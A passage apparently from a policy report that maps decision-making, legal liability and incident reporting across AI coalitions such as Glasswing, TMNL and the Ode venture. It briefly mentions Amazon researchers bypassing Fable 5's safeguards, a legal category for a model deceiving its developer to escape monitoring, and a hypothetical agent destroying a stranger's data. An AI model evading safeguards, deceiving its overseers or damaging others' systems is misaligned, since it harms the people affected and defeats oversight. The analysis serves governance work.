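4. The bank does not tell TMNL what it found or decided, which keeps it within EU privacy rules and avoids tipping off the suspect.

The banks therefore shared the search but kept the most consequential decision, whether to report a customer, to themselves. TMNL never learns how many of its alerts led to a report, so an overseer who wants to know whether the system works has to ask the five banks or the intelligence unit. TMNL may also find it hard to improve its search, since the banks don't tell it which alerts were false alarms.

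Another difficulty was how much an alert should contain. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) that an alert with too much detail would raise privacy and regulatory problems, while one with too little would be useless to the bank. The firm also noted that TMNL had not released its expected costs or how the five banks divided them. An overseer would want this information because a bank that pays most of the bills may have more influence than its formal vote suggests.

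Supervision worked mainly through the banks. TMNL was to have regular independent audits of whether it obeyed the law and kept to its purpose. But each bank kept monitoring its own payments, as Dutch law required, and could not hand that duty to the joint company. The Dutch central bank, which supervises banks' defences against money laundering, could still ask any of the five why it had ignored an alert. This is an advantage over a coalition whose members can shift responsibility to the joint body.

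The privacy objection to joint monitoring is that it exposes the payments of many people who aren't suspected of anything. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* warned individuals and businesses to expect stricter checks and perhaps more questions from their banks. Civil-liberties groups also object to the wider anti-money laundering regime. According to Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules*, banks that fear penalties ask for far more confidential data than they need, and some non-profit organisations and kinds of business struggle to open an account. The Dutch finance minister conceded in 2025 that the rules had gone too far.

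Most of that harm comes from how individual banks treat their customers and would exist without TMNL. Pooling could make it worse if a mistaken suspicion at one bank spread to all five. Requiring each bank to review alerts alone gives some protection, but less if several banks receive the same faulty alert and each finds it convincing.

Legislators ended the arrangement in its original form. The banks had already founded TMNL when the Dutch government proposed a bill to let banks monitor payments jointly and outsource the work, which the law firm Pinsent Masons considered a far-reaching change. The EU meanwhile adopted its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from mid-2027. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that in July 2024 the banks decided TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began winding the operation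 down. They were still looking for a model that could work under the new law. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* describes the same change much more gently, saying that TMNL "welcomed" the regulation and adapted its business to it.

In both Glasswing and TMNL, public authorities had more power to stop the system than most members did. But the Dutch banks had three years' notice and made the decision themselves, whereas Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 in an evening. On a map of TMNL, the five banks, acting together, would appear in the rows for starting and stopping the joint search. Most of Glasswing's partners would appear in the equivalent rows only for their own use.

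### The investor-backed ventures

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a company with investment firms to build AI systems inside other businesses. Both companies are formally joint ventures, but their owners may not share control.

The OpenAI Deployment Company, in which OpenAI holds the majority, has 19 outside partners, including the consulting firms McKinsey and Capgemini, but OpenAI (2026) describes it as an extension of its own business. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026), the investors have a guaranteed return of 17.5 per cent a year for five years. This guarantee makes them in some ways more like lenders than owners, and gives them less reason to ask how the company runs its deployments. Unless the shareholder agreement gives the investors a veto, an overseer can treat the company as part of OpenAI.

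Anthropic's venture, Ode, is probably a joint venture in substance too. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as its co-founders in May. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were each putting in about $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million. If shares are proportional to investment, Anthropic has about a fifth of the company. But they aren't always proportional, and the launch announcement from Hellman & Friedman (2026) calls Ode a standalone company without giving anyone's stake or board seats. It also lists Goldman Sachs among the other investors and no longer as a founder, so the term "founder" is not a reliable guide to who has power.

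A first map of Ode would have to be mostly guesses:

| Decision | Probable decision-maker | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains or changes the model | Anthropic, or a rival developer if Ode uses its model | Technical records of the project |
| Hosts it | The client or its cloud provider | The hosting contract |
| Admits clients | Ode's managers | Any investor veto in the shareholder agreement |
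| Sets permitted uses | The model's developer, then Ode and the client | The developer's terms and the client's contract |
| Watches use | The client from day to day; the developer for misuse | Logs and data-retention terms |
| Can stop it | The client; the developer for its own model | Termination clauses |
| Decides what is published | Ode and the client | Confidentiality clauses |

The row about stopping is less certain than it looks. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it can't. If Anthropic cut off a client for breaking its rules, Ode might be able to rebuild the system on another company's model. Anthropic's engineers also work alongside Ode's, so a record of who built something may not show which company was responsible for it.

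These ventures are still taking shape, so any account of them will soon be out of date. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes investors and AI companies still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a similar venture planned with the private equity firm Hg, which would have hubs in London and Berlin. An overseer shouldn't assume that the Hg venture will have the same terms as Ode.

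### Signs of a misleading map

A map can be accurate about formal rights and still mislead, most obviously when it names a coordinator that has no powers. TMNL didn't know what became of its own alerts, even though it would have looked like the natural body to question about joint monitoring in the Netherlands. A coordinator is useful to an overseer only if it can make members hand over records. The overseer can test this by asking the coordinator for a specific record that only a member holds, then seeing whether it can get the record and how long it takes. If the coordinator has to rely on goodwill, the overseer should deal with the members directly.

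A right to stop the system may also be impossible to use. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could obey only by cutting off everyone. If a contract had given some member the right to suspend foreign users, the map would have shown a precise control that didn't exist. The same problem arises if the organisation with the right can't see how people are using the system, or needs the agreement of partners who would lose money. Members should be able to show an overseer that someone has exercised the right in a rehearsal, with a log of how long it took. A total shutdown that works helps, but people hesitate to use it when hospitals or banks depend on the system.

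The last sign is a member with two roles, which is easy to miss in a table with one name per row. Amazon appears on Glasswing's map as both a partner and a host. It also owns part of Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) put its stake in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage in June 2026. Google, which has the same two roles in Glasswing, held about 14 per cent under a contract that capped its stake at 15 per cent. Both companies gain when Anthropic does well, so they might want to play down a fault in its model. Amazon's stake evidently didn't keep its researchers quiet, since its report led to the shutdown of an Anthropic model, but an overseer would still want to know who at Amazon approved the report and whether the company had held back others.

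Public bodies can have two roles as well. If ENISA did receive access, as the Financial Times reported, an EU agency that advises on cybersecurity was also using the model under Anthropic's terms. The US government helps to choose who enters the highest tier and can also order a shutdown, so it may be slow to criticise a choice it approved. An overseer can guard against this by listing all of each organisation's roles beside the map and looking for a second source wherever an organisation would be reporting on its own decision.

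## Finding who is responsible in law

Each law has its own test for who is responsible, so a decision map alone can't settle the question. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is mainly who developed the model and whose name it carries. In California and New York, it is who trained the model and how much that organisation earns. Under EU data protection law, it is who decides why and how to use personal data. A member that admits newcomers, monitors users and can stop the system may therefore have no duties under the California and New York laws if another member trained the model.

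### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Most duties under the AI Act fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity, and one organisation can be both provider and deployer.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must normally also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents.

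The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these terms. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary, says that a provider can place a model on the market through a cloud service or a link to other software, whether or not anyone pays. A coalition that offers its model only to invited members is therefore probably not exempt. A model that only its maker uses can also count as placed on the market if the maker needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU.

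Anthropic is clearly the provider of the Glasswing model wherever the Act applies, since it trained the model and offers it under its own name. Hosting by Amazon, Google or Microsoft probably doesn't change this. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. A partner that uses Anthropic's software to check its own code is a deployer. If the partner builds the model into a security product and sells that product in the EU, it becomes the product's provider, while Anthropic remains the model's provider.

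Under the Commission's guidelines, when several organisations develop a general-purpose model together, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator but may instead be the consortium itself, according to Freshfields. This depends on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The consortium doesn't seem to need to be a company, since the Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body" as well as people, companies and public authorities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could read the Act differently.

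The consortium example also covers only general-purpose models. The Cancer AI Alliance's model for choosing radiation patients has one narrow use, so the example wouldn't apply to a similar project in Europe. An overseer would have to use the basic definition of a provider, and might find that each hospital using the merged model under its own name met it.

A member that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it makes a significant change. The Commission assumes a change is significant when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If four members adapt a model one after another, each using a tenth of the original computing power, they use 40 per cent in total, but no member passes a third. It is unclear whether the Commission would add the four shares, though it would have a good argument for doing so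 if the members had planned the work jointly.

### A coordinator with no money or no access

Suppose five companies train a general-purpose model and appoint as coordinator a small association with two employees, no money and no access to the model. On the usual reading, the association is the provider despite its lack of access, because a provider can be a body that has others develop the model. It would have to document and test the model using only what the companies chose to send. If the Commission ordered it to withdraw the model, it could only ask the companies to comply, and it couldn't pay a fine.

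The Commission would probably do best to treat the consortium itself as the provider, as its guidelines allow. Otherwise any group of companies could escape most of the Act's force by appointing a coordinator with no money. But a consortium that isn't a legal person may have no money of its own either, and the Commission's ability to pursue the members might depend on their agreement and on national law. The Commission would have a stronger case if one of the five companies also offered the model under its own name, because that company could then be a provider in its own right.

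An overseer can spot this problem before anything goes wrong by asking for the contract that gives the coordinator enough money to do its job and access to the model and the members' records. If there is no such contract, the overseer should write to the members as well as the coordinator from the start, and ask each of them who it thinks the provider is.

### Which EU rules apply now

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force, but most of its rules for high-risk systems are not. The Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

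| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Main duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

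A high-risk system already in use when the rules for it start to apply is exempt from most of them until somebody significantly changes its design. Lawmakers explain in the 2026 regulation that the date the first unit came into use also counts for later units of the same type and model. A coalition could therefore start using a system at one member in November 2027 and extend it unchanged to forty others in 2028 without taking on the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An overseer should ask for dated proof of the first use and a record of every design change since.

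The postponement also delays evidence that would help an overseer work out who depends on whom. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other parts, setting out the information and technical access they will give it. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. But the members of a coalition have no duty under the Act to write these agreements before December 2027.

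### The revenue threshold in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

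Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law's civil penalties for breaking these rules also apply only to large developers, so the attorney general couldn't seek them against a joint venture below the threshold that ignored its duties.

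Consider a joint venture that earns $50 million a year and trains a frontier model itself. Each of its large corporate owners earns $2 billion. How much revenue counts depends on who controls the venture:

| Ownership | If no owner controls the venture | If the large owners do |
|---|---|---|
| Four owners with 25% each | $50 million | $8.05 billion |
| Two owners with 50% each | $50 million | $4.05 billion |
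| One owner with 51%, the rest held by small investors | $50 million | $2.05 billion |

With four equal owners, the first column is arguably right, because the definition refers to "a person controlling" the developer, and an owner with a quarter of the votes can't normally decide anything alone. The venture would then be a frontier developer but not a large one, even though companies worth many times the threshold own all of it. If one owner has 51 per cent, the second column is almost certainly right and the venture is a large frontier developer, because that owner can normally choose the board.

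The chapter defines neither "control" nor "person". Its definition of an affiliate closely resembles one in American securities rules, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. If a court borrowed that meaning, the shareholder agreement could matter more than the size of each owner's stake. An owner with 25 per cent might control the venture if the agreement let it appoint the chief executive and set the budget, while an owner with 51 per cent might not if every important decision needed unanimous consent. Two equal owners can each block a decision but cannot make one alone, and the statute does not settle whether the power to block is control.

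The attorney general could also argue that four owners who run the venture under a common agreement control it together. The legislature directed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. One stated purpose is to alert the public to risks from the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a venture that trains such a model isn't behind the frontier. But the legislature also recognised that smaller companies might someday pose catastrophic risks that might need further legislation, which suggests it knew a revenue test would leave some developers out. $50 million seems the better reading if the four owners vote independently, but the case for $8.05 billion is much stronger if they have agreed in advance how to vote.

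The totals are also approximate. If the 51 per cent owner already includes the venture's sales in its own accounts, the total is $2 billion, not $2.05 billion. Any other company this owner controls also counts, which could raise the total. Neither correction matters in the example, but either could in a case close to $500 million.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a joint venture can afford. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law targets developers of the most powerful and expensive models. A venture with $50 million in revenue would probably have to pay for such a model largely with its owners' capital, and capital contributions aren't normally revenue. A new venture also has no revenue from the previous calendar year, so without a controlling owner it would start below the threshold no matter how much its owners had invested.

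State officials have a chance to fix this, because California's Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027 whether to recommend changing the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced developers. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the definition. An overseer can't verify who controls a joint venture without its shareholder agreement, which is usually private, so the department might reasonably recommend counting the revenue of every owner whose stake exceeds a fixed percentage.

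### New York's wider definition of a person

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A computing test would have suited joint ventures better, because even a venture with little revenue needs a great deal of computing to train a frontier model.

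Unlike California's statute, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person". The term includes a joint venture, a syndicate, an association, a committee and any other non-governmental "group of persons acting in concert". A contractual consortium can therefore be a frontier developer in New York even if it has no company of its own. To treat a consortium the same way, California's attorney general would have to find that meaning elsewhere in California law.

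If four companies with $2 billion each in revenue train a model under a contract, New York could treat the group as one person and count at least $8 billion. If they instead do the work through a joint venture that earns $50 million, the venture is itself a person, and its owners' revenue counts only if they are its affiliates. New York, like California, does not define "control", so the owners could make the same argument in both states. The four could therefore have fewer duties if they form a company, even though a company with a board and accounts is usually easier to oversee than a contract.

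New York law may treat the owners of a joint venture as the developer along with the venture itself, without the state having to prove that any of them controls it. The law's definition of a developer includes someone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and owners who jointly decided to create the venture and train the model might count as a group acting in concert that initiated the training. The owners would reply that they only invested and that the venture's managers started the training. Minutes of the meeting that approved the training budget would be good evidence either way.

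New York will also require large developers to disclose who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only those with a stake of at least 50 per cent. The developer must update the disclosure every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important facts change, and must name three contacts for official questions. For a joint venture, this would give the state a starting point for a decision map, although a list of shareholders wouldn't show who holds vetoes or has the right to appoint managers.

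Only large developers have to file an ownership list with the state, so a venture that considers itself below the threshold because nobody controls it won't file the list that might prove it wrong.

The act fully exempts one consortium by name, Empire AI, through which New York universities and research institutions share computing power. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt only for their academic research on AI. Empire AI's exemption may not cover a company's own part in a joint project.

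### Joint control of personal data

EU data protection law has long had a category for shared responsibility. A controller decides why and how to process personal data (the "purposes and means"). Under Article 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), two or more controllers that decide this together are joint controllers. They have to agree openly on who does what, such as who answers people's requests to see their data, and make the main points available to the people whose data they process. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the agreement says. An overseer can also ask for the agreement and compare it with the decision map.

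The five Dutch banks in TMNL chose the aim and method of the pooled search, so they were probably joint controllers of at least that search, even though each bank decided separately which customers to report.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a body writes the rules but never handles the data. IAB Europe, an online advertising trade association, wrote rules for recording whether website visitors consent to targeted advertising. Software turns each visitor's choice into a short code called a TC String, which goes to the companies that buy and sell advertising space. The association had no direct access to the data its members processed and denied being a controller.

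In *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (March 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an industry association such as IAB Europe can be a joint controller of personal data. By IAB Europe's own account, the court found that the association helped to decide the purpose of the processing because it wanted its industry to go on trading advertising space within the law. It also helped to decide the means, because it gave members binding rules and technical specifications for the code that records users' consent choices. Its lack of direct access to the data made no difference. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that members had to give the association the information needed to identify users if it asked, which is one reason the court considered the code to be personal data for the association.

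An AI coalition that trains on personal data could easily have a coordinator like this. In a European version of the Cancer AI Alliance, for instance, the coordinating centre might write the rules for preparing patient records and training the model. Federated learning would protect patients' privacy well, because the centre would never see other hospitals' records. But if its rules were binding and it had its own reasons for wanting the model, the centre would have trouble arguing that not seeing the records meant it wasn't responsible.

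The judges decided, however, that the association's joint control doesn't automatically extend to what websites, apps and other third parties later do with visitors' preferences. An overseer who wanted to hold the association responsible for a particular advertisement would need separate evidence that it had influenced that later use. Likewise, a coordinator that set the rules for training a medical model wouldn't automatically be responsible for a hospital's later use of the model to refuse treatment.

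The court also left the Belgian court that had requested the ruling to check the facts, including how much influence the association really had. A body that only recommends good practice, as the Frontier Model Forum does, is less like the association in this case than a body whose members must follow its specifications. A court can also give joint controllers different degrees of responsibility for different stages of the work.

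The judgment is about personal data, so it doesn't make a rule-setter the provider of an AI model. It also has little bearing on a coalition that scans source code for flaws, unless the code or the users' logs contain personal data. Judges in other fields may still accept the argument that an organisation can share responsibility through the rules it writes, but that argument would be hard to apply under the AI Act, whose definition of a provider depends on development and marketing.

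### Gaps and overlaps

When companies share the computing for a training run, the resulting model can end up with no developer under California law. To be a frontier developer there, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one run, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but each company can argue that it used too little to count as the developer. New York's definition largely closes this gap by treating companies that act in concert as one person. An overseer in California should ask for the combined computing records and any evidence that one company directed the whole run.

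A coalition's claim that it is only evaluating a model also deserves some suspicion. Both states require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Glasswing's partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use. A coalition doing the same work could call it a test of the model and say that no report was due. How the partners used the results is a better guide than the name of the programme. If they used the results in their business for months, they were probably doing more than evaluating.

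In the EU, a contract can move the provider's role to a member that is poorly placed to perform it. Freshfields describes a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds the model into a system and sells it in Europe. The developer is normally the model's provider. But if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the system takes over the role, and that company may know little about how the developer trained the model. An overseer should therefore check whether the members' contracts contain regional exclusions and whether the developer knew that its partner was selling in Europe anyway.

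Overlaps are less dangerous than gaps because somebody is responsible, but they can recreate the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party waits for the other to act. If a joint venture asks one of its owners to train a model, both may be frontier developers with the same duty to report an incident, since the owner trained the model and the venture arguably initiated the training. The two can agree which of them reports, but an overseer shouldn't treat that agreement as releasing the other from its duty unless the law allows it.

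Ownership can also split EU supervision of a single deployment between authorities. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the 2026 regulation, it also generally supervises a system built on such a model if the same provider, or companies in the same "undertaking", made both. An undertaking is a term from EU competition law for companies that act as one economic unit. National authorities still supervise deployers outside the undertaking. If a developer owns most of a joint venture, the AI Office might supervise both the model and the venture's system. If four equal owners run the venture and only one supplies the model, national authorities may supervise the system while the AI Office supervises the model. The members then answer to two sets of officials and might describe their roles differently to each.

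An overseer can find many of these problems by asking every member to state in writing which legal role it has under each law and which role it thinks the others have. If nobody claims to be the provider or the developer, there is a gap, and if two members do, the overseer can ask which of them will carry out each duty. The written answers also make it harder for a member to change its account later. For example, a company that told a data protection authority it helped set the rules for training would have to explain why it told the AI Office it was only a customer.

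## Getting incidents and findings reported

The coalition member that notices a problem is often not the one that has to report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. An overseer who hears only from the developer's monitoring team will therefore probably miss many incidents.

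An incident here means an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it. A finding is something members learned by using the system, such as a flaw in widely used software. Either can reach an overseer in several ways, each with its own obstacle:

- A law can require a member to report. The duty usually falls on the developer, which may not have heard about the incident.
- A contract can require one member to notify another, but the information may then go no further.
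- A member can volunteer what it knows, unless confidentiality terms forbid this or its lawyers fear that someone will use the information against it.
- An employee can go to the authorities, but the law protects few of those who work for a partner.
- A member can complain to a government about another member. It may depend on the firm it complains about, or compete with it, which gives the overseer a reason to doubt the complaint.

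### The Glasswing confidentiality terms

Glasswing's partners signed agreements with confidentiality terms to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, and according to Anthropic, the partners themselves wanted those terms. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that they sought assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Some secrecy was clearly justified, because publishing details of unpatched vulnerabilities would have shown attackers what to target. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the project on April 7, 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta.

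Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object that a non-disclosure agreement prevented "any information sharing with other organizations" about critical vulnerabilities. He asked Anthropic to nullify that part of the agreement, arguing that a large hospital with access to the model should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software. He wanted OpenAI and other developers with similar programmes to allow the same, and said no developer should use a contract to keep critical risks from the government. The letter appears in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

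On May 18, Anthropic said publicly that it was changing its position. The week before, it had begun telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion. They could tell security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* explains that under those norms, whoever finds a flaw typically gives the affected company 90 days to fix it before going public. Anthropic said that the programme had matured and that wider sharing would help defenders most.

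Accounts differ on how much the original terms prohibited. Gottheimer described a total ban on sharing findings with other organisations. Anthropic replied that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", only protections within the agreements partners signed. But a clause in an access agreement can be as binding as a separate NDA. Quartz reports that the old policy required partners to keep findings inside the programme, but that banks with access were already sharing findings with community and regional banks that had no access.

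Some participants had also published findings. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, Mozilla disclosed in May that the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Palo Alto Networks published 26 vulnerabilities on May 13. Those flaws were in the companies' own products, so the terms may have mainly restricted what partners could say about other people's software. It is also possible that partners didn't follow the terms strictly. Determining which explanation is right would require seeing the contracts.

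It is also unclear whether Gottheimer's letter caused the change. His office credits the letter, but Quartz reports that he sent it on May 18, several days after Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms. American Banker says only that he released it that day, so he may have sent it earlier, and his press release says he had "previously called on" Anthropic to act. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a legislator's letter can make a coalition more open, though Anthropic may well have known that criticism was coming.

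The new terms allowed partners to share findings but did not require them to. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now formally warn small banks about a flaw in software they all used, but it could also say nothing. The published wording mostly covers what partners found by using the model. It is less clear that a partner could report a fault in the model itself or an accident caused by its own use, and an overseer would want written permission for both.

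If Anthropic's account is right, the secrecy came from the coalition's members, not its dominant developer. Each of some fifty organisations had flaws of its own to hide, and so had a reason to ask for silence. An overseer who assumes that a powerful developer is silencing its partners should ask the partners what secrecy they requested.

### Amazon's warning and the June suspension

In June 2026 Amazon, a Glasswing partner, took a concern to the government, and Anthropic's two newest models went offline. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal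 report that Jassy personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

It isn't certain that Amazon volunteered the warning. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects the conflicting accounts. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Accounts of what happened next also conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, while a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same method. Anthropic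 said officials had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic complied by suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It said that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. It also reported that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. But Amazon was right that the safeguards had a gap. Anthropic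 trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

Members of Congress wanted to know what the government had based its decision on. On June 18 two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As described by Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, they asked:

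- what risk the department saw in leaving the models online
- what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls
- whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools could not
- how other developers could tell whether their own models might face similar restrictions

They asked for answers by the end of the following week. At that point the government had given no official explanation.

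Access came back in stages. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant new ways around its safeguards and opened a channel for outside researchers to report them to the company.

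As an investor in Anthropic and a host of its models, Amazon stood to lose money if its warning hurt Anthropic. But it also develops its own models and might gain if a competitor had a setback. A warning that costs the witness money is usually more believable, but Amazon had so many interests on both sides that an overseer can't infer much from its motives.

The case is also weaker evidence that coalition members are valuable witnesses than it first appears. Fable 5 was on public sale, so Amazon didn't need to belong to Glasswing to test it. If the government did ask for Amazon's view, the case mostly shows that officials can get an answer when they know whom to ask. Kachwala's *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* reports that security leaders at other companies, including Nvidia, another Glasswing partner, then took the opposite side and asked the government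 to lift the restrictions. They had an interest too, since they wanted to use the models for defence.

A rival's report is best treated as a reason to run a test. In June the useful test was whether weaker models already available to anyone could do the same thing. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested its safeguards and agreed that they were very strong, but it would have been better for the department to publish its own assessment. There is a case for acting before such a test is finished, because attackers could exploit a serious gap within hours. But a partner that expects any warning to shut down a model it relies on will be more reluctant to give one, which worsens the volunteer's dilemma.

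### Reporting deadlines

The main legal deadlines for reporting apply to whoever developed the model or system. The coalition's other members may have no duty to report.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
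| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, normally to the national authority where the incident happened | Serious incidents involving that system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

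The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" narrowly. Tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or losing control of the model, counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into a stranger's network and destroyed $5 million of data would normally fall outside the definition.

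A partner can still report a critical safety incident in California, because the law lets any member of the public do so. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a partner can't use that law to check whether the developer has reported, and each member can assume that another has.

The EU code asks for more follow-up. Developers that sign it must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and research papers, and give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report. In a coalition, these channels help partners pass information to the developer. *Overview of the Code of Practice*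 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing is optional and that developers can show they comply with the AI Act in other ways.

Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, but it is still a useful model for a coalition's own rules. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The Commission's *Article 73* also lets a company send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so uncertainty about the cause doesn't justify a delay.

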